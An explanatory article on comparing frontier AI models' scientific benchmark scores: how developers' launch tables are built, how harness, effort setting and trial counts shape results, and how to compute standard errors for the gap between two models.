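# Comparing frontier AI models on scientific benchmarks: how scores are reported and which differences can be trusted

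## What a scientific benchmark score is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scientific benchmarks test AI models on tasks such as answering exam questions in chemistry or physics, or analysing real research data with software tools. Companies publish a model's scores when they release it, usually alongside scores for rival models, and outside testers run many of the same benchmarks. Researchers, buyers and journalists compare the scores, and most of them assume that the model with the higher score is better.

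OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 is a typical case. OpenAI said it believed Astra was the best model in the world for scientists and cited a new high on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of research workflows, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). On the same day, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis also ranked Astra first on that benchmark in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Astra on CritPt v2, a set of physics research problems, and on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert exam questions.

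Astra's first place means that it is the better model for science only if four things are true, and nobody can check any of them from the two scores alone. The tasks have to resemble the science that the reader cares about. Both models have to have worked under comparable conditions. The graders have to have marked right answers as right. The gap between the scores also has to be larger than the gap that chance produces when one model takes the same test twice.

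As of December 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are their developers' flagships. Google's newest model is Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described on 18 November as a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) compares new Chinese models with these three. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), belongs in the comparison because it ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a ranking on a coding test, with 67.2% against Astra's 64.1%.

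### Three families of test

Exam-style benchmarks are the oldest type. The best known is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers, so random guessing gets about 25% right. An invented example would be a question that gives a compound's molecular formula and the peaks in its NMR spectrum, then offers four structures, only one of which would produce those peaks. Experts with a PhD get 65% right and skilled non-experts get 34% even with access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue of tests.

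GPQA Diamond was the standard science test for years. It was one of the first two benchmarks that the research group Epoch AI ran, chosen because it was convenient, widely used and not yet too easy. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matching the human experts' score. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which the software company Vellum called the highest published score. A model that scores 96% misses about eight of the 198 questions and one that scores 95% misses about ten, and a difference of two questions is little basis for ranking models. Specialists call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

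Artificial Analysis publishes a composite index, a single number that combines scores from several benchmarks. In June 2026, GPQA Diamond still counted for 6% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it as saturated, while still calling it an exceptional evaluation of scientific reasoning. GPQA Diamond can still separate weaker models, but it provides almost no information about which of the leading models is ahead.

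Humanity's Last Exam is the larger and harder successor in this family, with 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. HLE-Diamond is a revised set of 1,000 of these questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Because Humanity's Last Exam includes the humanities, even a clear lead on it only partly reflects ability in science.

The next family consists of research problems with a checkable answer. A specialist may need a long time to solve one, but a program can verify the result at once, and there are no options to guess from. CritPt has 71 research-level physics challenges, and its revision, CritPt v2, has 70. The model answers with a number, a symbolic expression or a short Python function. SciCode does the same for scientific programming, with 288 test subproblems drawn from 80 laboratory problems in 16 disciplines. An invented problem in the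 style of SciCode might ask for code that builds the matrix describing a magnet's interacting spins in one subproblem, finds the energy levels in another, and computes the magnetisation at a given temperature in a third. The grader runs the code and checks its output.

In the third family, the model works as an agent, repeatedly running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a project led by Stanford researchers, has 70 tasks of this kind from scientists' own work. In one, the agent receives satellite images of 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet, taken over a melt season, and has to follow an expert's protocol to classify each lake by how it drained. Others involve proving an inequality in the proof-checking language Lean, or measuring how far immune cells have moved into melanoma tumours.

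Biology has newer tests of the same sort. The Vals Science Index, which OpenAI also cited for GPT-6.2 Astra, requires a model to interpret real biological data and run experiments on a simulated system until it can infer how the system works. GDPx, which Kan and colleagues use, has 206 tasks across eleven domains, including biology and materials science, for an average of about 19 tasks per domain.

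| Benchmark | Family | Tasks | What the model hands in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Exam | 198 | One of four options |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Exam | 2,500 | A short answer |
| HLE-Diamond | Exam | 1,000 | A short answer |
| CritPt v2 | Research problem | 70 | A number, formula or Python function |
| SciCode | Research problem | 80 problems in 288 test parts | Code |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Agent workflow | 70 | Files such as analyses, simulations and proofs |

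The tests closest to real research are among the smallest, because a workflow takes experts far longer to build and check than an exam question, and takes a model far longer to attempt.

Even the agent workflows do not cover all of science. In *EAIRA*, a scheme from Argonne National Laboratory for judging AI research assistants, Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025) argued that multiple-choice questions cannot by their nature measure depth of reasoning or the ability to solve a problem step by step. They recommended tests in controlled, lab-like settings, which the agent workflows resemble. They also recommended observing how working scientists use the models, at scale and across many fields, which no benchmark in the table does.

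### How one score comes about

GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 68.1% on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* (Snorkel AI supports the benchmark with a grant). Many decisions went into that score.

The Terminal-Bench team reports that scientists proposed 920 tasks, reviewers approved 464 of those proposals, contributors submitted 386 tasks for review, and 70 made it into the release. Reviewers checked that each task was scientifically sound and that a program could verify the outcome. They also excluded tasks that the best models of the day already solved easily, calibrating this release against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from July 2026. Astra's 68.1% is therefore a share of tasks chosen partly because they were difficult for two earlier models, and it does not estimate how much scientific work Astra can do.

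The next decision is the exact model version, and brand names don't reliably identify it. OpenAI reports a score nine points higher for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark. By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity added to Fable. Safeguards can affect a science score because they may block a question. In some test setups, a second model, called a fallback model, then answers instead.

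Then the tester picks an effort setting, the developer's control for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models on the leaderboard ran at "max", Grok 4.7 at "xhigh", and Gemini 3.8 Flash at "high". The setting can decide a ranking. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at max effort but is tied at 62 one step down, at xhigh.

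A model also needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and step limits during a test. GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, while Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran in mini-SWE-agent. Each leaderboard row therefore describes a model together with a harness, and a good harness can make a mediocre model look better than it is. Small changes in prompts or settings can change a score a lot, as Epoch AI warns about its own results.

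Differences in setup may explain why Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40% on the leaderboard but 52.6% in Anthropic's own table, as relayed by Vellum. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own figure of 64.6%, reported in The Next Web (2026), is lower than the leaderboard's. Astra therefore leads Fable 5.1 by 12 points on the developers' figures and by 28 on the leaderboard.

Once the setup is fixed, the model attempts the tasks, and each attempt at one task is called a trial. GPT-6 Astra had three trials at each of the 70 tasks, 210 in all. Repeated trials matter because a model's output is partly random, so it may fail a task it completed before. Artificial Analysis sets the temperature, which controls the degree of randomness, to 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value. It also repeats a request up to 30 times when a developer's server fails, so that a dropped connection isn't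 counted as a wrong answer.

The number of trials depends on the benchmark and the tester. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond once and the 40 hardest CritPt v2 problems five times each, while Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond 16 times for most models. Cost is one reason agent benchmarks get few trials, since GPT-6 Astra's 210 trials cost about $5,000.

Grading turns each trial into a pass or a fail. On Terminal-Bench-Science, each task has its own automatic tests, which run on the agent's files in a separate environment from the one where the agent worked. CritPt has an official grading server. For HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis uses a language model to judge whether the answer matches the reference answer. Even though GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, Epoch AI gives no credit when a model fails to state its choice in the required format. Under that rule, an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged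 15% over 16 runs, ten percentage points below what guessing would score, so its result partly reflected how it formatted its answers.

The last step is to average the results. GPT-6 Astra passed 143 of its 210 trials, or 68.1%. Testers call this figure pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks and trials. A task passed in two of its three trials scores two thirds of a point. The figure is also a task-weighted average, in which every task counts equally, so the 19 life sciences tasks have more than twice the influence of the 8 Earth sciences tasks. In a domain-weighted average, each field would count equally.

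### What a comparison can answer

Claude Opus 5.5 came second on the same leaderboard with 63.3%, or 133 passes out of 210. People draw at least three conclusions from a pair of scores like this, some better supported than others.

Counting passes is enough to show which model did better on these tasks in this run. Astra had ten more, so it did better unless the graders made mistakes. That result is of little interest to anyone not involved in the comparison.

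A model's score can change when it repeats the same tasks under the same conditions. The spread of these results is called run-to-run variance. In the physical sciences, Opus 5.5 passed 31 of 51 trials and Astra passed 30. One different result would have tied them, so their order is almost no guide to which would do better if someone ran the test again. Running more trials makes the comparison more reliable, because lucky and unlucky attempts increasingly cancel out.

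To show which model is better at this kind of science, the 70 tasks have to represent all the similar tasks that could have been written. Tasks differ in difficulty, and a task that is hard for one model may be easy for another, so a different 70 would have given different scores. This variation is called between-task variance, and running more trials of the same tasks does not reduce it. Running the eight Earth-science tasks a thousand times each would show precisely how two models compare on those eight tasks, but not how they compare on Earth science in general. That requires more tasks, and the tasks have to match the claim being tested. The Terminal-Bench team wants agents to carry out laborious workflows so that scientists have more time to define questions, form hypotheses and interpret results. OpenAI's claim to have the best model for scientists also covers that other work, for which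 a lead on Terminal-Bench-Science is at best indirect evidence.

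## What the developers publish about their own and rival models

OpenAI's claim to have the best model for scientists comes from a launch page, the announcement a developer publishes on the day it releases a model. Launch pages usually contain a table comparing the model's scores with those of rivals, with footnotes underneath. Developers also publish system cards, which are long technical reports on how they tested a model and what risks they found. The score tables can mislead even when every number is correct, because the company that sells the model also chose the tests, the rivals and the settings.

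### One launch table, row by row

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the September model, compares two OpenAI models with three from Anthropic and one from Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eight rows of its table cover benchmarks in science, mathematics or medicine. They include FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and HealthBench Professional, a set of medical questions. OpenAI built GeneBench Pro, MedChemBench and LifeSciBench itself.

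| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival shown | Rivals with an empty cell | What OpenAI discloses about the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 22.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 52.6% | Gemini | Nothing |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 97.6% | 83.0% | Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, 87.8% | Gemini | Nothing |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 94.6% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 95.3% | None | Nothing |
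| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | Empty | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0% | Gemini | Nothing |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 60.5% | Claude Fable 5, 60.9% | None | OpenAI ran the Claude models, with GPT-5.4 as grader |
| GeneBench Pro | 37.1% | 32.3% | None | All four | Both Fable models refuse most questions |
| MedChemBench | 49.3% | 47.4% | None | All four | Both Fable models refuse most questions |
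| LifeSciBench | 60.3% | 59.9% | None | All four | Both Fable models refuse most questions |

OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials or an error bar (a range that shows how uncertain a score is) for any of these rows, and it doesn't name the harness it used for Terminal-Bench-Science. Each score in the table is the highest the model reached at any effort setting. OpenAI ran the GPT models in its research environment or through its API, the interface that programmers use. It warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its prompts and tools differ.

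When the number of attempts per task is missing, it can sometimes be worked out from the score. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so Astra's 64.6% can't come from one attempt per task, where 45 passes make 64.3% and 46 make 65.7%. It can't come from three attempts per task either, the number the public leaderboard uses, because 135 passes out of 210 make 64.3% and 136 make 64.8%. Fable 5.1's 52.6% doesn't fit three attempts either, but five attempts would fit both scores. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 do fit three attempts, with 47, 45 and 63 passes out of 210.

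All this assumes that every task counted and that each attempt either passed or failed. If so, the row probably combines scores from different sources. Vellum reported at the time that the top score on the public leaderboard was around 30%, for Opus 5, which is the figure OpenAI printed. Fable 5.1's 52.6% is the figure from Anthropic's own launch. OpenAI seems to have run Astra itself, copied one rival score from Anthropic and taken the rest of the row from the leaderboard. None of that is improper, and in this case it favored Anthropic, since the leaderboard later gave Fable 5.1 only 40%. But the table doesn't show that the 12-point gap at the top of the row is between scores from two companies' separate test runs.

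### How true numbers can flatter a model

Astra has the highest score in seven of the eight rows, in line with OpenAI's statement that it sets new records across a suite of mathematics and science tests. But in three of the seven, the only other model with a score is OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, and a fourth row is pure mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, the lead over Gemini is 0.7 points, or between one and two questions out of 198. On HealthBench Professional, the lead is 2.5 points in a test that OpenAI ran and an OpenAI model graded. Terminal-Bench-Science is the only row with a large lead over a rival in natural science. That lead may well be real, since Artificial Analysis ranked Astra's successor first on the same benchmark in November.

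Many launch tables print the best score in each row in bold, so a lead of 0.7 points on GPQA Diamond is marked the same way as a lead of 12 points on Terminal-Bench-Science.

In OpenAI's table, Astra trails all three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 by almost eight points. Vellum noticed that OpenAI leaves this result out of the announcement's text. Astra also scored 61.2 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index in the same table, behind Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1). At the top of the page, OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI deserves some credit for printing both rows, because they let readers correct that headline, though most people who hear about a launch never read as far as the table.

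Empty cells are harder to correct for. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a score in only two of the eight rows, and in one of those it comes second, ahead of every Claude model, so it might have done well in others. OpenAI says the biology cells for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are empty because those models refuse most questions, but it gives no reason for the empty Claude Opus 5 and Gemini cells in the same rows. OpenAI didn't always need a published score to fill a cell, since it ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional itself. The table also has no column for any open-weight model, so readers can't use it to see how far behind Kimi or DeepSeek is.

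When a developer leaves out a benchmark, nothing in its report shows the omission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 dates from 1 September, the same week as the Astra launch. It has a section on a corrected version of CritPt, the physics benchmark, but none on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's table includes GPQA Diamond but not CritPt. There are innocent explanations, such as the saturation of GPQA Diamond. But of OpenAI's eight tests, only Terminal-Bench-Science, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench Professional have a section in Anthropic's document, so readers could not use the two documents to compare the companies' models on physics.

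The effort rule can also bias a comparison. Suppose a model has five effort settings that are equally good, and luck gives them scores of 58, 61, 60, 63 and 59. Their average is 60.2, but a developer that reports the maximum publishes 63. If the rival's score comes from a run at one setting, the developer's own model gains almost three points from luck. In practice, more reasoning usually does help, and then the maximum describes the model at its most expensive. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that a task in the Artificial Analysis index costs about $4 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $26.54 with Claude Fable 5.2. Fable leads that index by three points but costs more than six times as much per task, so two models that both run at "max" aren't using equal resources.

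Limits on the number of steps can matter even more. On a test of hacking skill, OpenAI reports 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for Astra. It explains in a footnote that Sol's score is an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI knew enough about its own model to spot this problem, but might not notice it in a rival's.

### Where the rival's score comes from

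Anthropic ran most of the tests of its own models in-house. The scores it reports for other companies' models generally come from those companies' published results or from public leaderboards, though in some cases Anthropic ran the tests itself.

When Anthropic copies a GPT score from OpenAI, nobody can accuse it of having run the model badly, because OpenAI's engineers had every reason to get the best out of it. But a copied score depends on the conditions of the original test, which rarely fit in a table cell. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI lists Astra at 95.9% and Fable 5.1 at 84.3%, with a footnote that the Claude scores reflect three modifications to the test. Anyone who wants to know whether those modifications helped or hurt has to look them up in Anthropic's system card. The same model can also have different scores on the same test in different launches. Vellum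 lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, a figure it copied from Anthropic's launch table, while OpenAI's own table has 18.1%. Anthropic's figure is 1.5 points higher, a difference twice the size of Astra's lead over Gemini on GPQA Diamond.

Journalists who combine several developers' figures in one table carry over these differences. R&D World (2026) published an unusually careful table of this kind in June. For the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, it lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own harness, and Claude Fable 5 at 84.3%. R&D World also warns in its notes that harness changes affect other comparisons. Without the "with Codex CLI" label, the two models would appear nearly tied under equal conditions.

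The model names also cause confusion, because Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards and only vetted organisations can use Mythos. In the system card, Anthropic tests whichever version suits the question and labels which one it used. Mythos 5.1 leads on most of Anthropic's internal and partner benchmarks for the life sciences, but a biologist who reads that result and subscribes to Fable 5.1 may find that it won't answer their questions. OpenAI has also mixed the two versions, disclosing in a footnote that the scores in the Fable columns for two tests outside science come from Mythos. It did not substitute Mythos scores in its biology tests, perhaps because it had none to use.

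### The November launches

Comparisons on launch pages go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and compared it with GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's best model, which OpenAI replaced eight days later. According to Anthropic's figures, relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a coding test at the xhigh setting, against 42.8% for Astra, and more than doubled Astra's score on a robotics test that Anthropic ran internally.

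At the top of its page, Anthropic presents scientific achievements before benchmark scores. In testing before the release, the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These results are better evidence of what a model can do than an extra point on a benchmark, but they are poor evidence of which model is better, because Anthropic chose them after seeing the results and no rival attempted the same problems with the same time and help.

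OpenAI's main scientific figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is a nine-point gain on Terminal-Bench-Science over its own previous model. The new model's implied score depends on the baseline, since adding nine points to OpenAI's September score for the previous model gives about 74%, while adding them to the leaderboard's score for that model gives 77%. Newsroom America also reports OpenAI's claim that the gain came at less than a third of the cost, which may matter to a laboratory as much as the score.

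OpenAI did compare the new model directly with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and reported a lead of 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. It added in a footnote that Fable's leaderboard result excludes nine tasks in which a fallback model had answered. The two scores are therefore averages over different sets of tasks, and which model this favours depends on how hard those nine tasks were. 极客公园 complained that OpenAI's headline results look different once one reads the footnotes, which are in very small type. That is a fair complaint about the page's layout, but OpenAI did disclose the exclusion, so critics can take it into account.

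### Tests that the developers build themselves

In 2026 OpenAI also built its own scientific benchmarks. LifeSciBench is the largest, with 750 tasks and contributions from 173 scientists. GeneBench Pro covers genetics. OpenAI published the newest, BioBasicsBench, on 6 November, with 100 routine tasks from wet labs, where researchers experiment on biological samples. OpenAI argues in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that the benchmark is needed because everyday lab work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, while existing benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers. BioBasicsBench gives the model raw experimental data. A hypothetical task might show a blurred gel with one band in the wrong place and ask whether the sample is contaminated or the experimenter loaded the wrong lane.

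It's a good argument, and few organisations outside the big developers can pay dozens of scientists to write tasks. But a company that writes its own benchmark can choose tasks that suit its model, train the model on similar material, or withhold disappointing results.

The LifeSciBench results suggest that OpenAI did not simply design the benchmark to showcase GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 60.3% and the previous flagship, Sol, scored 59.9%, a difference of three tasks if the set scored in September contained all 750. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which outsiders built, the two models are 42 points apart, partly because the Terminal-Bench team screened its tasks against Sol, which lowered Sol's score. A writer could therefore present Astra as either a leap for science or a standstill by quoting only one of the two benchmarks.

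The gain on GeneBench Pro is larger, but its reported size varies by source. OpenAI's page lists 37.1% for Astra and 32.3% for Sol, a gap of 4.8 points. Vellum, writing about the same launch, gives 37.8% and 28.7%, a gap of 9.1 points, which is nearly twice as large. OpenAI may have updated its page after a rerun, or Vellum may have copied the numbers wrongly. Without trial counts or error bars, readers can't judge which figure is more plausible.

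OpenAI published no rival scores on its biology tests, so these September results don't show how Claude or Gemini would perform, and "best on LifeSciBench" means only the better of two OpenAI models. The refusals are a legitimate reason to leave out the Fable models, because a model that declines to answer would score near zero, which would measure its safeguards rather than its ability in biology.

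OpenAI included rival models in its earlier FrontierScience test, which has an olympiad set with short answers and a research set in which a judge model, GPT-5, marks answers on a ten-point scale. According to Dataconomy, GPT-5.2 scored 77.1% on the olympiad set, Gemini 3 Pro 76.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 71.4%. On the research set, GPT-5.2 scored 25.2% and Opus 4.5 17.5%. OpenAI selected the tasks using its own internal models. If it discarded tasks that those models could already solve, the selection probably put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage, while the use of an OpenAI model as judge could have helped it. Given this uncertainty, the one-point lead over Gemini is far too small to trust. The lead of almost eight points over Opus 4.5 on the research set is more notable, but it depends on GPT-5's marking.

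Internal tests can be much smaller. Bio-Probe, for example, uses 21 unpublished experiments. Unpublished results are useful in a test because they can't have been in a model's training data, but being unpublished also makes them scarce. If all the experiments count equally, each is worth 4.8 points, so a ten-point lead amounts to about two experiments. Developers can use such a result to decide that a model is worth a closer look, but not to rank two good models.

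The life sciences chapter of Anthropic's system card covers BioMysteryBench, protein design, organic chemistry and laboratory protocols, along with tests with outside names, such as LatchBio's bioinformatics set and a hard version of ProteinGym. So each company leads on biology tests that it picked, and the two sets of tests have no section or row in common. Google DeepMind launched its latest test, the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, in November through Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, but it covers office-style work with complex visual files, so it doesn't help compare the models on science.

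### Whose conditions should count

Developers can reasonably defend testing their own models because they know which prompts, tools and limits suit them, as the footnote about the 300-turn limit shows. A tester without that knowledge may get a lower score because of a poor setup. The setup can greatly affect a score. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard setup and 99% with one adapted to OpenAI's interface, according to a post from the test's organisers reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026).

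Developers can also publish results sooner than independent testers. On launch day, they may be the only people who have had enough access to run a long test, and by the time independent results appear, another model may have taken the lead. Customers of Codex or Claude Code also use the model inside the developer's own harness, so a score with that harness describes the product they use better than a score with a neutral one.

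The last argument is weakest when applied to launch tables. OpenAI's scores come from its research environment or its API, and it says these can differ from what ChatGPT users get. Most customers also don't use the effort setting that produced the highest score. A score can fairly describe the model at its limit without describing the product well, but developers tend to present it on launch pages as a description of both.

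When OpenAI measured how often models from different companies misbehave while operating a computer, it used a generic harness and left out protections that it normally deploys. It said this was for "a fair comparison", but acknowledged that the companies' safeguards and tool implementations still differed. Comparisons on scientific benchmarks need common conditions for the same reason, because those scores also depend on both the model and its harness.

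Outside testers come closer to comparing models under the same conditions, and they cover models that developers leave out. Artificial Analysis compared models at their top effort settings in November and placed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 on its index, between GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. It also published results that a developer would be unlikely to advertise. GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than GPT-6 Astra on its index of coding agents, and it had a hallucination rate of 59% on a test of how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. OpenAI's September page had listed a rate of 4.2% for the previous Astra on an internal hallucination test, with no rival scores beside it. These rates don't contradict each other, because the two tests measure different things, but both are useful to a scientist who wants to know whether the model will invent a reference value.

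The developer's score is useful to a laboratory that has already chosen a vendor, because it shows how well the model works in that vendor's software. A laboratory that is still choosing should prefer the outsider's score, even when it arrives a few weeks late, because fewer things differ between the tests apart from the model. Developers could make their scores more useful for comparison by printing, next to each one, who ran the test, at what setting, in which harness and how many times. This would take little effort, since they already have the information for their own models.

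## The statistics of a difference between two scores

Even if every launch table showed who ran each test, at what setting and how many times, readers would still need to know how large a gap chance alone can produce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a method for calculating this. Miller works at Anthropic, but the formulas are standard ones that other sciences have used for decades, and they don't favor any company.

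### A benchmark as a sample of tasks

Miller assumes that the tasks in a benchmark are a random draw from a huge, unseen population of similar tasks. A model's true score is its average over that population, and its benchmark score estimates the true score. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, calls the average over the population "generalized accuracy" and the average over the actual questions "benchmark accuracy". NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

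The choice of tasks affects a comparison even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two such models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where one gets 50 right and the other gets 52. With a different 100 questions of the same kind, each model's count would typically shift by about five, so a lead of two is little evidence that the second model is better.

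Benchmark developers don't draw tasks at random. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, screens its tasks. The calculations below therefore describe a best case, because they account for chance in which tasks were included but not for bias in how people chose them.

The basic quantity is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimated score and the value it estimates. If s is the score on one task and n is the number of tasks, then

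SE = √(Var(s) / n)

When each task gets one pass-or-fail trial, Var(s) is p(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks passed. A model that gets 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 85.8% to 94.2%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95% of the time. Epoch AI's own GPQA Diamond runs of eight leading models up to 2025 had standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points.

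Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. Adding tasks is expensive when experts need days to write each one, so testers often rerun the tasks they already have.

### What repeated trials can remove

Miller splits the score on a task into two parts. One is the average the model would get if it attempted that task endlessly, and the other is the luck of the particular attempt. The variance splits in the same way, into between-task variance and run-to-run variance. With K trials per task,

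SE² = (between-task variance + run-to-run variance / K) / n

Running each task K times reduces only the run-to-run part of the variance, which is divided by K. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of passing a task, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance of x is then 1/12. A single pass-or-fail trial has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 over all the tasks. The total variance is therefore 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4 with one trial per task, and 1/12 + 1/(6K) with K trials.

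Two trials per task remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths. Unlimited trials would remove two thirds, which would cut the standard error by 42%. Any further reduction requires more tasks. Miller advises adding trials only until the run-to-run variance divided by K is small compared with the between-task variance. In this example, ten trials achieve 90% of the reduction in variance that unlimited trials would.

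Counting repeated trials of the same question as separate questions makes the standard error too small. Sixteen trials at each of 198 questions produce 3,168 answers. In Miller's example, treating them as answers to 3,168 different questions gives a standard error of 0.9 points, while the correct figure is 2.2. With more trials, the wrong figure would approach zero, even though the benchmark still had only 198 questions. The correct method is to average the trials of each question first and then calculate the standard error from those averages.

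Miller advises against another shortcut, lowering the temperature until the model always gives the same answer. Suppose that a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that at temperature zero it always gives the answer it previously gave most often. It will then always pass a question it used to get right 60% of the time and always fail one it used to get right 40% of the time. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one trial is the same as before, and repeating the trial can no longer reduce it.

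### The gap between two models

If two scores are independent, their variances add, so

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 2.1 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.0 points. A difference is resolved when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, which here requires a lead of at least 5.9 points.

That formula is too pessimistic when both models attempt the same tasks. If the sample happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall together and the gap changes little. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences. With r as the correlation between the two models' results across tasks,

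SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B)

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports that the correlation r is usually between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. For two models near 90% on GPQA Diamond, pairing lowers the standard error of the gap from 3.0 points to 2.5 if r is 0.3, 2.1 if r is 0.5, and 1.7 if r is 0.7. The smallest lead that counts as resolved falls from 5.9 points to 4.9, 4.2 and 3.2 respectively. Pairing uses only data the tester already has.

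The gain may be growing as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate models. The correlation in the formula is slightly different, since it concerns whether the models fail on the same tasks, but the finding suggests that leading models have similar weaknesses.

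Launch tables don't include task-by-task results, so readers usually have to guess r. Wang offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model makes one attempt per question, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. For two models with similar scores, this amounts to assuming r = 0.5.

Pairing and repetition work best together because each removes noise that the other does not. The table extends Miller's even-difficulty example to two models on a 198-task benchmark, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models' underlying chances of success.

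| Trials per task | SE of one score | SE of the gap, unpaired | SE of the gap, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | 5.0 points | 4.6 points |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

With one trial, pairing hardly helps, because most of the noise is random variation that is independent between the models. With unlimited trials, pairing halves the variance of the gap. (Miller's paper prints a reduction of one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but its formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12.) Wang found a bigger gain on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. For typical pairs of models scoring around 50%, an unpaired comparison of single attempts needs a gap of 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated attempts lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

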